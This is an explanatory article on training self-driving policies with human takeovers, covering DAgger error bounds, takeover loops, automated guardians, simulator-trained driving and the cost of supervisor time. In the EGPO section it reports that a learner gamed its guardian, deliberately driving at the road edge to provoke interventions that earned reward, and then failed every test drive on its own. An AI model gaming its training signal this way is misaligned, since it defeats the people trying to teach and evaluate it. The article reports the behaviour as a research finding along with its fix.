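# Human interventions in training self-driving policies: what they cost, how to learn from them, and how to prevent catastrophic forgetting

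## How a driving policy learns from a person at the wheel

In human-in-the-loop training, a person supervises a self-driving car while it is still learning. When the car is about to make a mistake, the person takes the wheel, drives out of trouble and hands control back. The training software then uses a record of this to change how the car drives. An *intervention* is any correction the person makes while the car is driving itself. A *takeover* is an intervention in which the person drives for a time; industry reports often call it a disengagement. *HD Map in the Loop Framework for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by He, Ying and colleagues, lists intervention alongside two other forms of human involvement, demonstrating good driving and evaluating what the car did.

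A *driving policy* is a function that maps what the car senses to steering, throttle and braking, or to a planned path. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs on production cars in China. It takes in seven camera views and the readings of a laser scanner, and it returns 32 candidate paths for the next six seconds, each with a score. The car starts along the top-scoring path, and a tenth of a second later the policy plans again. The policy contains a neural network with about 140 million weights, which are the numbers that training changes.

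Researchers do much of this work in simulators, where a crash does no damage. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) is a lightweight simulator that generates unlimited road layouts and can place traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on them. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) renders city streets with traffic, pedestrians and weather. A policy can drive in CARLA from camera images alone, or from images plus measurements such as speed.

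### Two ways to learn to pass a row of cones

Suppose a car is driving in the right-hand lane and a row of traffic cones closes that lane ahead. A competent driver sees the cones early, moves left, passes them and moves back.

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions a human took in the same situations. For example, people drive past cones many times while software records what the car senses and what the driver does at each moment, such as moving left, but not why the driver does it. Training then adjusts the network's weights until its output is close to the driver's actions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a policy this way on about 14 hours of human driving.

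*Reinforcement learning* uses no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training raises the score accumulated over time. In the CARLA experiments, the score, or reward, rose with speed and progress toward the goal, and fell with collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane. Such a formula can penalise a necessary manoeuvre. On a two-lane road, the only way round the cones is through the opposite lane. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, consider it intractable to write a reward that produces overtaking, yielding, emergency stopping and negotiation with other drivers all at once.

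Trial and error is also slow, and it causes too many collisions to be acceptable on a real road. The CARLA policy trained for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues call a limited amount for the field. In MetaDrive, the strongest reinforcement learner that Li, Peng and Zhou tested had about 2,770 collisions during training before it could reach its destination in 82 percent of new test drives.

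### Why small errors compound

Imitation avoids the crashes during training but is vulnerable to *distribution shift*, a gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy reaches when it drives. Every demonstration shows the approach to the cones as a human drives it, with the car already moving left at 40 metres. If the policy reacts slightly late, the car is 15 metres from the first cone and still in the closed lane, a view that no demonstration contains. The network still outputs an action, but nothing in its training makes that action reliable, and a second poor action takes the car into a situation even less like the demonstrations.

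*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) compared time-to-collision in the training data of SimLingo, a widely used camera-based policy, with time-to-collision in the policy's own simulated driving. Time-to-collision measures how close the car is to hitting something. Near-collisions were rare in the training data but frequent when the policy drove, and collisions accounted for roughly 80 percent of its failed routes.

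*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in ordinary turns at junctions. Given recorded frames, all from places where a human driver had put the car, four leading models planned between 86 and 95 percent of turns correctly. In a *closed-loop test*, where the policy's actions change what happens next, six models passed an average of 36 percent of turns, even under a more lenient rule. For one model, garage, the researchers also checked whether the position it planned for two seconds ahead was within a one-metre corridor around the human's path. Inside junctions, it fell outside the corridor on 2 to 3 percent of frames when the car was where the human had been, and on 12 percent when the model drove on from its own positions. Scores computed on recorded frames are therefore weak evidence of how well a training loop works.

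### How fast the errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical account of this growth. Let T be the number of steps in a drive. Each step costs between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is somewhere it should not be, and J is the expected total cost over all T steps. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the human, measured on the states the human visits. For plain imitation, a result that goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, guarantees only

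J(policy) ≤ J(human) + T²ε

One factor of T counts the opportunities for a first error. The other counts the steps that this error can spoil.

A drive of ten seconds at ten decisions a second has T = 100 steps. With an error rate of 1 percent, ε = 0.01 and the bound is T²ε = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. This is already the maximum for a drive of 100 steps, so the bound rules nothing out. Even a policy that agrees with the human 99 times in 100 could, as far as the bound shows, be in the wrong place for the whole drive.

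That is an upper bound. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a case in which the policy never recovers from its first error. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. With ε = 0.01, the expected loss over 100 steps is about 37 steps, compared with one step if each error spoiled only its own step. The quadratic growth is clearest at low error rates. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in a drive of 100 steps and about 18.8 in a drive of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the expected loss.

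Ross and colleagues then prove a second bound:

J(policy) ≤ J(human) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate on the states that the *policy* reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the drive if the human drives from the next step on. If a human could always get the car back in line within about five steps, u is about 5 and the extra cost is at most 5 × 100 × 0.01 = 5. With u = 1, it is at most 1. But if one wrong action can wedge the car among the cones for the rest of the drive, u is 100 and the bound is back at 100, so the bound grows linearly with the length of the drive only if mistakes are recoverable.

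The two bounds also use different error rates, the first measured on the human's states and the second on the policy's own. A policy that errs on 1 percent of the human's states may err far more often on its own states, as garage did. The second bound helps only if training can lower the error rate on the policy's own states.

### DAgger, step by step

The procedure that Ross and colleagues proposed for this is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

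1. The human drives. The software stores each state with the human's action and trains a first policy on these pairs.
2. The policy drives. For every state it reaches, the human supplies the action they would have taken there.
3. The software adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the one to keep.

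In the cone example, the second round contains the late approach at 15 metres, now labelled "brake and steer hard left". The human can optionally control the car for a fraction of the steps in early rounds, though Ross and colleagues report that letting the policy drive alone after the first round often works best.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a bad steering command can send the kart over the edge. Plain imitation did not improve with more human laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added one lap per round, about 1,000 data points, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

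Fifteen rounds is far fewer than the theory requires. With finite data, the guarantee needs a number of rounds that grows with u²T², which is on the order of ten thousand for T = 100 even when u is 1. The guarantee also assumes that some policy the learner can represent matches the human on all the states visited. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, therefore cautions against treating the bounds as a guarantee of performance with limited data.

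Later theory has complicated the case for DAgger. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without extra assumptions, no method, including DAgger, can keep error from growing with T² in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can achieve linear growth if the human acts consistently, one network serves every step and can represent the human's behaviour, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the policy for giving low probability to the human's action. Under those conditions, DAgger has no general advantage over plain imitation.

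That result is a poor fit for steering, however. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that it requires a kind of exact agreement with the human that no learner can reach when actions vary continuously. The paper constructs control problems in which any simple, smooth policy trained only on demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system damps out disturbances. Some remedies need no human in the loop: policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies with richer randomness, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states.

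The argument for correcting a policy in the states it reaches itself rests mainly on experiments. The cleanest comparison used a robot arm. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) held the number of labels at 26,373 and changed only where they came from. Labels on the expert's states gave 66.7 percent success, and labels that included the learner's states gave 87.8 percent. Increasing the expert-only set to 111,555 labels raised success to only 78.8 percent. In driving, Gao and colleagues took an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19 percent of turns in one simulator. Training on driving logs raised this to 51 percent, and DAgger raised it to 76 percent. Leaving out the samples labelled on the policy's own states lowered the pass rate by 9 points in that simulator, and by 14 and 15 points in two simulators where the model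 had not trained.

### The takeover loop

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) explains why DAgger is unpleasant for the person doing the labeling. The person has to label every state, including ones no sensible driver would ever reach. The labels also don't move the car, so the person can't feel their effect and tends to respond late and then over-correct. In a real car, somebody also has to keep it from crashing. Human-gated variants of DAgger address these problems by having the person watch throughout and decide when to take over.

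The takeover loop runs at every step. The policy proposes an action aₚ. The person either accepts it, by doing nothing, or overrides it with an action of their own, aₕ. An indicator I is 0 when the person accepts and 1 when the person overrides. Li, Peng and Zhou write the action that the car executes as

a = I × aₕ + (1 − I) × aₚ

Steering ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). The car is heading for the cones and the policy proposes 0, straight on. The person steers −0.4, so I = 1 and the car executes 1 × (−0.4) + 0 × 0 = −0.4. Once the car is past the cones, the person lets go, so I = 0. The policy proposes +0.1 and the car executes that. The formula never blends the two actions, since I is always 0 or 1.

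The software then saves the step in a *replay buffer*, a collection of past driving steps that training samples repeatedly, so a two-second takeover can contribute to many updates. In the method of Li, Peng and Zhou, each entry holds the state, the policy's proposed action, the value of I, and the human's action if there was one. Unlike DAgger's dataset, the buffer includes the rejected action alongside the one that replaced it. Steps without a takeover are also informative. Spencer and colleagues treat a supervisor who doesn't intervene as having judged the driving good enough.

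When a person takes over to prevent a collision, the buffer contains nothing about what the policy would have done next. According to He and colleagues, the stored states also come from a mixture of human and policy driving and may differ from those the policy meets alone. A drop in takeovers during training is encouraging, but only a closed-loop test without the supervisor can show that the policy drives safely by itself. Li, Peng and Zhou ran such tests after each training iteration, on road scenes held out from training.

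The loop above describes live training, in which the policy changes while the supervisor is still in the seat. A full session in the MetaDrive experiments of Li, Peng and Zhou took about 50 minutes. The policy was updated between drives, so the same person could soon correct the revised policy's new mistakes. Training on takeover records from deployed cars happens later and elsewhere. It is a form of *post-training*, which means further training of a policy that already drives. The cars that Ren and colleagues describe save the 30 seconds before each takeover and the 30 seconds after it, and the researchers assembled 11,162 such segments. The drivers in those segments were trying to get somewhere safely. Some reacted late, some took over when the plan was sound, and researchers cannot tell from the logs alone what the drivers would have done a second earlier. The logs also cannot include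 the newly trained policy's mistakes, because they were recorded before it existed.

Both kinds of training alter a network that can already drive, and both can damage it. *Catastrophic forgetting* is a sharp loss of earlier skill caused by training on new data. *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) describes the standard case, in which a network learns task A, then trains on task B without access to A's data, and quickly loses its skill at A. The same weights serve both tasks, so changes that help with one can harm the other. A policy trained only on corrections that steer left around cones, for example, might start veering left on an empty road. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that in simulated driving, too many passes of reinforcement learning cut a policy's success rate from 55.09 to 45.12 percent. It attributes the fall to forgetting, though separating forgetting from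 other causes takes tests designed for it. *Continual learning* is training in successive stages to gain new skills while keeping old ones. It is harder for a driving policy than for an image classifier because, as *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) observes, every update to the policy can change which situations the car gets into next.

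## Whether the training loop needs a human at all

There are four main arguments that a training loop for driving needs a person. First, every update changes which situations the policy gets into, so old corrections may not cover its new mistakes. Second, a programmed reward omits much of what makes driving good. Third, trial and error on a real road is dangerous. Fourth, rare situations that are not in the training data keep appearing.

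There is good evidence that present methods need people, and that cheaper substitutes can do some of the work people do. The evidence does not support the much stronger claim that no training loop could ever do without people.

In a takeover loop, one supervisor notices that the car is about to err, prevents the crash, shows a better action and, in doing so, expresses an opinion about what good driving is. Researchers have built substitutes that do some of these jobs and leave the rest to people, who are often far from the car.

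### New mistakes after every update

Suppose a policy used to move left too late for the cones, and corrections fixed this. It now moves left early, but sometimes pulls out in front of a faster car in the left lane. The old policy rarely reached that situation, so the old corrections barely cover it. If the supervisor stopped giving corrections after the first round, the buffer would contain few or no examples that teach the policy to check the gap.

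The training loop needs a fresh supply of correct actions, but they don't have to come from a person. A program that already drives well could correct the learner in any situation, at any hour.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, put such a program in the supervisor's place. Their method, EGPO, uses a guardian with two parts: an expert policy that can already drive, and a switch that decides when it does. At each step the learner proposes an action a, and the expert policy supplies E(a), the probability that it would have chosen a itself. The switch compares E(a) with a threshold η:

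- If E(a) ≥ η, the car executes a.
- If E(a) < η, the car executes an action drawn from the expert policy, and the software records an intervention.

The learner trained in MetaDrive for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. Peng and colleagues then tested it without the guardian, on 50 road scenes held out from training. It reached its destination in 85 percent of drives and had 0.56 collisions per drive, compared with 86 percent and 1.26 for the expert policy.

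However, the researchers already had a policy about as good as the one they were training. They had trained it with reinforcement learning, using very large batches of data, a doubled collision penalty and extra penalties for dangerous actions. When they used weaker expert policies, which succeeded in 60 and 30 percent of test drives, the learner had more collisions during training and collected less reward. EGPO therefore makes most sense when a good driving policy exists but can't run in a real car, for instance because it relies on information that only a simulator provides.

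Knowing when to step in also takes skill. Peng and colleagues tried a simple rule that called in the expert policy whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road edge, and success fell from 85 to 57 percent. They explain the drop by saying that nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance.

The learner can also exploit an automated guardian. It collects reward while the expert policy drives, so it can score well by provoking interventions. In a version with no limit on interventions, the learner drove straight at the road edge and relied on the guardian to intervene. Without the guardian, it failed every test drive. EGPO prevents this exploitation by penalizing the learner for interventions and adjusting the penalty according to how far their number is from a set limit.

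If no expert policy exists, a model of a human supervisor can be used instead. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, built such a model from human data they collected on a driving simulator. The model starts as a copy of the untrained policy network. As demonstrations accumulate, training reduces the squared difference between the model's actions and the person's. The model only needs to give roughly correct demonstrations, at about the standard of an ordinary participant.

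The model then supervised reinforcement learning in two CARLA scenarios. In one, the policy controlled the pedals while the car turned left out of a side road into traffic that never yielded. In the other, it steered through dense highway traffic while a separate program controlled the speed. Unaided reinforcement learning struggled in the left turn, and every method that used the model's guidance learned much faster. The best learner slightly outperformed the model, covering an average of 21.28 metres of the turn before finishing or crashing, against the model's 20.70, and its results varied far less. A mediocre supervisor need not limit the learner's performance if the learner can also improve from a reward.

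People still supplied the demonstrations, wrote the reward and set by hand the conditions under which the model would intervene, which differ from one scenario to another. Fixed conditions help when comparing algorithms, because every algorithm gets the same supervisor. But that supervisor can't react to a danger its designers failed to foresee, and it doesn't get tired as a person would. Wu and colleagues did test bad guidance by replacing a third of the demonstrations with random actions, and their method performed almost as well. Random errors are an easy case, however. If a person always brakes half a second late, a learner can pick that up as a habit.

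The most direct evidence about shifting mistakes comes from a robot arm. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained an intervention agent at the same time as the policy it assists. The agent repeatedly chooses which of three controllers will move the arm:

- the policy in training
- a controller that steers the arm back toward the path of a successful demonstration
- a program written for the task, which can, for example, reopen the gripper and try a grasp again

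The agent learns from experience how much each choice is worth, minus a penalty for using either kind of help. The system also periodically withdraws help for a while to test how the policy performs alone. It lengthens these periods after several passes in a row and shortens them after a safety failure. Robot-gated methods also let the learning system decide when to ask for help, but a person provides it, whereas here software usually does.

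In one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as its success rate rose from 0 to 88 percent. Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77 percent of the training steps with the newer system. The figure was 54.03 percent with HIL-SERL, in which an operator makes the corrections, and 18.84 percent with an earlier automated system that learned before training when and how to intervene and then stopped learning. The gap between the two automated systems is consistent with help going out of date as a policy improves, but the newer system also had the task-specific program, which could also explain it.

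The 0.77 percent figure also slightly understates how much help the system needed. People or software intervened on 56.04 percent of steps, slightly more than the operators did in HIL-SERL, so software had taken over most of the interventions without making them less frequent. People also had to record the demonstrations and write the task programs. When Lin and colleagues removed those programs and allowed no human correction, success dropped to zero on both tasks they checked. In the full system, a person could still override the arm, and did so mainly early in training. The 0.77 percent includes only the steps this person controlled, not the time they spent watching. A car that misjudges a gap on a highway may also be unable to try again, as a robot arm can after a failed grasp.

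### What a programmed reward leaves out

EGPO's expert policy and Wu and colleagues' learner both depended on a hand-written reward. Such a reward scores only what its designers thought to include, while a human takeover can carry information about what they left out, such as a driver's unease at passing too close to a cyclist.

*DriveZero* (2026), from a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, seriously challenges the idea that this information is necessary, because its policy starts from random weights and never imitates a human driver. Software turns recorded scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of driving logs, into small interactive worlds. The policy drives one car, while other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. Pedestrians always repeat their recorded movements. Training ran 196,608 of these worlds at once on 96 graphics processors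 and took about 21 hours. At five steps per simulated second, that comes to roughly 330 years of driving.

The reward is fairly short. A collision costs 1 point, and leaving the road costs 2 or so, depending on speed. Either event ends the drive. Reaching a goal earns 0.5 points, once. At every step before a crash, the learner also earns

(1/110) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆

where 110 is the number of steps in a training drive. Each q is a score between 0 and 1. The six scores cover crossing lanes, following the centre line, keeping off the kerb, comfort, time-to-collision and speeding. Because they multiply, a smooth ride can't make up for a near miss. Five perfect scores and one of 0.2 give a product of 0.2, whereas their average would be 0.87.

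The Xiaomi team then used this policy to train a second one that drives from camera images alone. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths on recorded scenes, the best camera version scored 95.3 and the human drivers in the recordings scored 94.8. The breakdown is more interesting than the total:

| NAVSIM score | Human drivers | Camera policy |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 100 | 99.2 |
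| Staying on the drivable area | 100 | 99.4 |
| Time-to-collision | 100 | 97.3 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Total | 94.8 | 95.3 |

The policy outscored the humans by covering more ground, but it did worse on every safety measure in the table. In the team's illustrated examples, the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. Perhaps the driver was dawdling, or perhaps the driver had a reason that the recording doesn't capture, but the score is the same either way. The result shows that a programmed reward and enough simulated practice can produce competent driving. It is much weaker evidence that the reward is complete, since the test is another programmed score.

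Human driving also remains in the system in less obvious ways. The logs supply the scenes, and the training goals are places the recorded car later reached. A smaller camera policy scored 93.92 when the team trained it on human paths and 93.61 when they trained it on paths from the simulator-trained policy. The simulator-trained policy's paths led to a higher score, 94.41, only when the team also used that policy to generate different routes through the same scenes. A recording can't provide those routes because it contains only the one the human took.

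*World Engine* (2026), a project that retrains driving policies on reconstructed dangerous scenes, gives a plainer example of a misleading score. One variant of the training raised the share of dangerous scenes that the car got through without colliding or leaving the road from 74 to 87 percent, but its progress score fell from 46.7 to 32.5. A car can avoid many collisions by covering less distance. The full method reached 89 percent while keeping progress near its original level, but its developers still warn that their hand-written reward may miss nuances of human driving preferences. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists making rewards reflect driving quality as one of the central open problems.

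Interventions can partly replace a programmed reward. When Peng and colleagues set the reward to zero, so that the learner had only the guardian's interventions to learn from, the success rate fell only slightly, from 85 percent to 79 percent. The guardian had itself learned from a programmed reward, so this result shows that interventions can pass on a standard of driving, but it can't show that they improve on the programmed reward.

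Takeovers from production cars are better evidence on that point. In Ren and colleagues' logs, 35.8 percent of takeovers involved navigation and 33.5 percent involved lane changes, compared with 22.3 percent for obstacle avoidance. One driver took over because the car failed to make a right turn on its route. A reward based only on collisions and comfort would not have penalized the car for going straight.

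Some human judgement about good driving is therefore hard to avoid, but it doesn't have to come from a driver. Engineers can write it into a reward, and reviewers can supply it by judging recorded drives. A takeover adds a judgement made as the situation happens, by someone with a stake in the outcome.

### Practising without a crash

The clearest reason to keep a human supervisor during live training is that a policy can crash while it explores. The reinforcement learner that crashed thousands of times in the MetaDrive simulator could not have learned that way on a real street.

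A guardian reduces the danger, but only as far as the guardian is itself safe. Peng and colleagues prove this for EGPO:

V ≤ ε / (1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK / (1 − γ))

V is the expected number of failures during training, where the discount factor γ sets how quickly later failures count for less. At any step, the expert policy's own action is unsafe with probability at most ε. K measures the largest range of actions the switch accepts in any situation, and it shrinks as η rises.

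For an expert policy that errs once in 10,000 steps (ε = 0.0001), with γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 0.01 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 1.2 failures. This is a weak guarantee for an expert that errs so rarely. Collisions during training stayed close to zero in the experiments, so the bound is loose, but it still shows how ε and η affect the guarantee. The bound is proportional to ε, so an expert policy that errs half as often halves it. Raising η also lowers the bound by making the switch stricter, but above η = 0.05 the learner's performance fell because it had less freedom to try things for itself.

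The same team ran a small trial with a human guardian. On a single training map, the learner reached 90 percent success after 15,000 steps, most of which it drove itself. A reinforcement learner with a safety constraint but no guardian needed 185,000 steps for a similar result. One map is too little to generalise from, but the trial suggests that researchers keep using people because a human can supervise competently on the first day, before anyone has trained an expert policy.

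Simulation removes the physical danger, and the Xiaomi and World Engine teams both do their exploring there. The difficulty is making the simulator match the road closely. *World Engine* describes software that rebuilds recorded scenes in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would capture from a new position. The images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path, which is where a policy that is making mistakes is likely to be. The simulated traffic also doesn't fully match real behaviour, particularly for pedestrians and cyclists.

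Someone therefore has to test the retrained policy on a road. The World Engine team did this with a policy for Huawei's driver-assistance system, first trained on 80,000 hours of real driving. In simulated tests, the retrained policy had 45.5 percent fewer collisions with vehicles that swerved into its lane. On about 200 kilometres of road in Shanghai, the driver had to take over from the original policy once and never from the retrained one.

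That road test is too short to tell the two policies apart. A policy that needs one takeover per 200 kilometres on average has a 37 percent chance of driving any given 200 kilometres without one. The simulated tests are stronger evidence because they cover more than 10,000 scenarios. The road test also needed a person ready to intervene, because its result is a count of takeovers.

Xiaomi's team has also put its simulator-trained policy on a small fleet of cars in real traffic, with separate software to detect other road users and map the road. *DriveZero* describes a demonstration on a crowded city street but gives no mileage or takeover count and does not mention whether a safety driver was on board. The demonstration is evidence that the policy can drive on a real road, but it gives little indication of how often the policy would need help there.

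### Situations that nobody recorded

Simulated practice can prepare a policy for a rare situation only if that situation gets into the simulator. The World Engine team automated much of this work:

1. Train a policy to imitate human driving.
2. Run it through the recorded scenes and flag those where its planned path hits something or leaves the road.
3. Rebuild the flagged scenes in the simulator and generate variations in which the other road users behave differently.
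4. Retrain the policy by reinforcement learning on the variations, mixed with ordinary driving, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The search flagged 5,340 of roughly 50,000 recorded scenes. Retraining on them raised success from 74 to 89 percent on 288 held-out dangerous scenes, each four seconds long. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, the researchers estimate that ordinary training would have needed about ten times as much recorded driving for a comparable gain. The search automates what a human supervisor does at the wheel, finding where this particular policy fails so that training can concentrate there.

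The search can turn one recorded cut-in into hundreds of different ones, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't find a kind of danger that no car has recorded. A retrained policy will have new weaknesses, so in principle it should go through the search again. But when the researchers tried several rounds on their smaller model, which has 58 million weights, the policy tended to become unstable.

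Driving logs are also biased because the cars that collect them rarely crash, so a simulator trained on those logs has few crashes to learn from. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) reports that such simulators fail systematically in dangerous situations, and proposes one that can predict bad outcomes as faithfully as good ones. To check it against reality, the researchers staged pedestrian crossings and recorded them with a research van, so the missing data still came from people.

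Engineers can also add situations that the logs lack by hand. Sudden braking by the car in front is rare in nuPlan, so the Xiaomi team programmed it. Each vehicle just ahead of the learner has a 3 percent chance of becoming a candidate, and at every step each candidate has a 5 percent chance of braking hard to a standstill. This works well for dangers that an engineer has thought of, but real traffic also contains others. In a real-car experiment, takeovers returned when the researchers introduced new traffic.

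### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis are the obvious counterexample to all of this, because they have no driver on hand to take over. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a service in which software does part of the supervisor's job on board. A separate system checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks the ones that fail. Software also does much of the reviewing afterwards, with a program called the Waymo Critic looking for poor driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers concentrate on the most complex remaining cases.

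A mature system can evidently drive passengers without a person in the front seat. This is direct evidence about deployment but only indirect evidence about training, because a company could remove the driver from the finished car after the system had learned from human drivers for years. Waymo accepts that road driving will never turn up every unusual case, and relies on simulation to find some of them first.

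Suppose a self-driving car enters a road closed for construction. A supervisor at the wheel could correct it on the spot and leave a record of what it should have done. With nobody on board, the mistake has to be discovered afterwards, and engineers or software then have to work out the right action.

Both sides can use Waymo as evidence. Waymo says its safety data show that its cars, with no supervisor on board, already make roads safer in the cities it serves. Yet after more than 200 million driverless miles, its engineers still study the hardest cases.

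These arguments do not show that training will always need a human driver. Fresh corrections have to come from a competent corrector, but that can be a program. Better simulators would reduce the problem of dangerous exploration. Unforeseen situations are hard for people too, and we can't tell from today's failures how well future policies will handle them. The argument about rewards is the most fundamental, because acceptable driving depends on what other road users will accept. But people can express that through traffic laws, written rewards and reviews of recorded drives, none of which requires them to drive during training.

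## Counting the cost of human participation

Researchers usually report human effort during training as a *takeover rate*, the share of driving steps in which a person is in control. The rate is easy to compute from the log, but it leaves out most of what the person does.

### Fifty minutes at the wheel

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), a method by Li, Peng and Zhou, learns from takeovers which actions a person would accept. Each session in MetaDrive lasts 50 minutes and has 30,000 steps. On average over three sessions, the supervisor overrode the policy on 8,316 steps (a takeover rate of 27.7 percent), or about 14 minutes of driving by hand. For the other 36 minutes, the supervisor kept both hands on the wheel and watched for mistakes.

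The takeover rate falls as the policy improves, but the supervisor's hours don't. At a rate of 5 percent, the supervisor spends 3 minutes of each training hour driving and 57 minutes watching, and can't do anything else while watching.

The rate also doesn't show how often control changes hands. A rate of 10 percent over an hour means 6 minutes of driving by hand, which could be six one-minute takeovers or 180 two-second ones, one every 20 seconds. Grabbing the wheel every 20 seconds is presumably more tiring, but frequent takeovers may teach the policy more. When HACO's supervisors took over rarely and drove for long stretches, the policy completed 40 percent of its test drives, compared with 83 percent in the main experiment, although the rarer style was tried only once.

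Supervisors also need rest. Each HACO experiment lasted nearly an hour, and the participant then rested for at least three hours. On that schedule, one person can complete two sessions in an eight-hour day.

The equipment for simulated training is cheap: a steering wheel, pedals and a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. A real car costs far more to run. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on campus roads at Tianjin University, using a vehicle with a laser scanner, a camera, radar, a navigation system and an onboard computer. They report about two hours of training, but their 100,000 steps at ten per second would take nearly 2 hours 50 minutes. The car shared the roads with pedestrians and cyclists, and a driver had to be ready to take over throughout.

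### What the supervisor's time buys

H-DSAC, the method developed by Li, Wang and colleagues, learns from takeovers without a programmed reward, as HACO does. Both teams used MetaDrive to compare their method with other human-in-the-loop methods and with reinforcement learners that had no human supervision. In the table, the 2022 rows come from Li, Peng and Zhou and the 2025 rows from Li, Wang and colleagues. A collision with any vehicle or obstacle, even a traffic cone, counts.

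| Study | Method | Training steps | Steps driven by hand | Training collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,770 |
| 2022 | PPO | 1,000,000 | 0 | 24,340 |
| 2022 | HG-DAgger | 50,000 | – | 38 |
| 2022 | IWR | 50,000 | – | 77 |
| 2022 | HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 |
| 2025 | SAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,940 |
| 2025 | PPO | 1,000,000 | 0 | 45,120 |
| 2025 | DSAC | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 |
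| 2025 | HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 34,900 | 56 |
| 2025 | IWR | 50,000 | 37,100 | 49 |
| 2025 | PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 |
| 2025 | H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 |

SAC, PPO and DSAC are reinforcement learning algorithms. HG-DAgger is a human-gated form of DAgger. IWR copies human actions and gives extra weight to takeovers. H-DSAC extends PVP.

H-DSAC's supervisor drove 60 percent fewer steps by hand than IWR's. But both sessions lasted 50,000 steps, or about 83 minutes at ten steps a second, so H-DSAC did not reduce the supervisor's total time.

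SAC had about 92 times as many collisions as HACO in the same study, mostly because it drove 33 times as many steps. Per thousand steps, SAC had 2.8 collisions and HACO had 1.0. The rates differed much more in the 2025 study, at 7.9 for SAC and 0.6 for H-DSAC. Both SAC averages probably understate the danger at the start of training, when the policy has learned the least.

Supervised training still produced 30 collisions in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, which would be far from safe on a real road. This is partly because the simulated roads are hard. When a person drove all 50,000 steps in the 2025 study, the car still had 23 collisions.

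These comparisons rest on very few people, with only one participant in each HACO experiment. The HACO team ran the main experiment three times, but HG-DAgger and IWR only once because human time was short. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated H-DSAC and PVP three times but give no spread for HG-DAgger or IWR. The difference between H-DSAC's 32 collisions and PVP's 34 is smaller than the variation between runs. The supervisor's habits also matter. HACO's supervisors tended to slow down to get the car out of trouble, and the trained policy drove slowly and yielded often.

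### An experiment with 40 supervisors

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) recruited 40 people aged 21 to 34 to test a method called Hug-DRL. None had guided a learning policy before. They sat at a CARLA driving simulator with a steering wheel and three monitors. The policy controlled only the steering and had to overtake three slower vehicles on a two-lane road, sometimes with pedestrians crossing. A collision ended the attempt. Participants took over by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the policy regained control once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

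Hug-DRL is a reinforcement learner with a programmed reward, but it also learns from takeovers. Training pushes the policy toward actions with a high predicted reward and, after a takeover, toward the person's action. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, an earlier version of the paper, give a formula for how strongly the policy should copy the person. In simplified form, the weight is

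w = λᵏ × (max(eᴬ, 1) − 1)

A is how much more future reward the learner predicts for the person's action than for the policy's own. If A = 0.5, the bracket is about 0.65. If A is zero or negative, the weight is 0 and the policy does not copy the person. λ is slightly below 1 and k is the attempt number, so the person's influence fades as training goes on. This weighting is meant to make Hug-DRL tolerant of clumsy supervisors.

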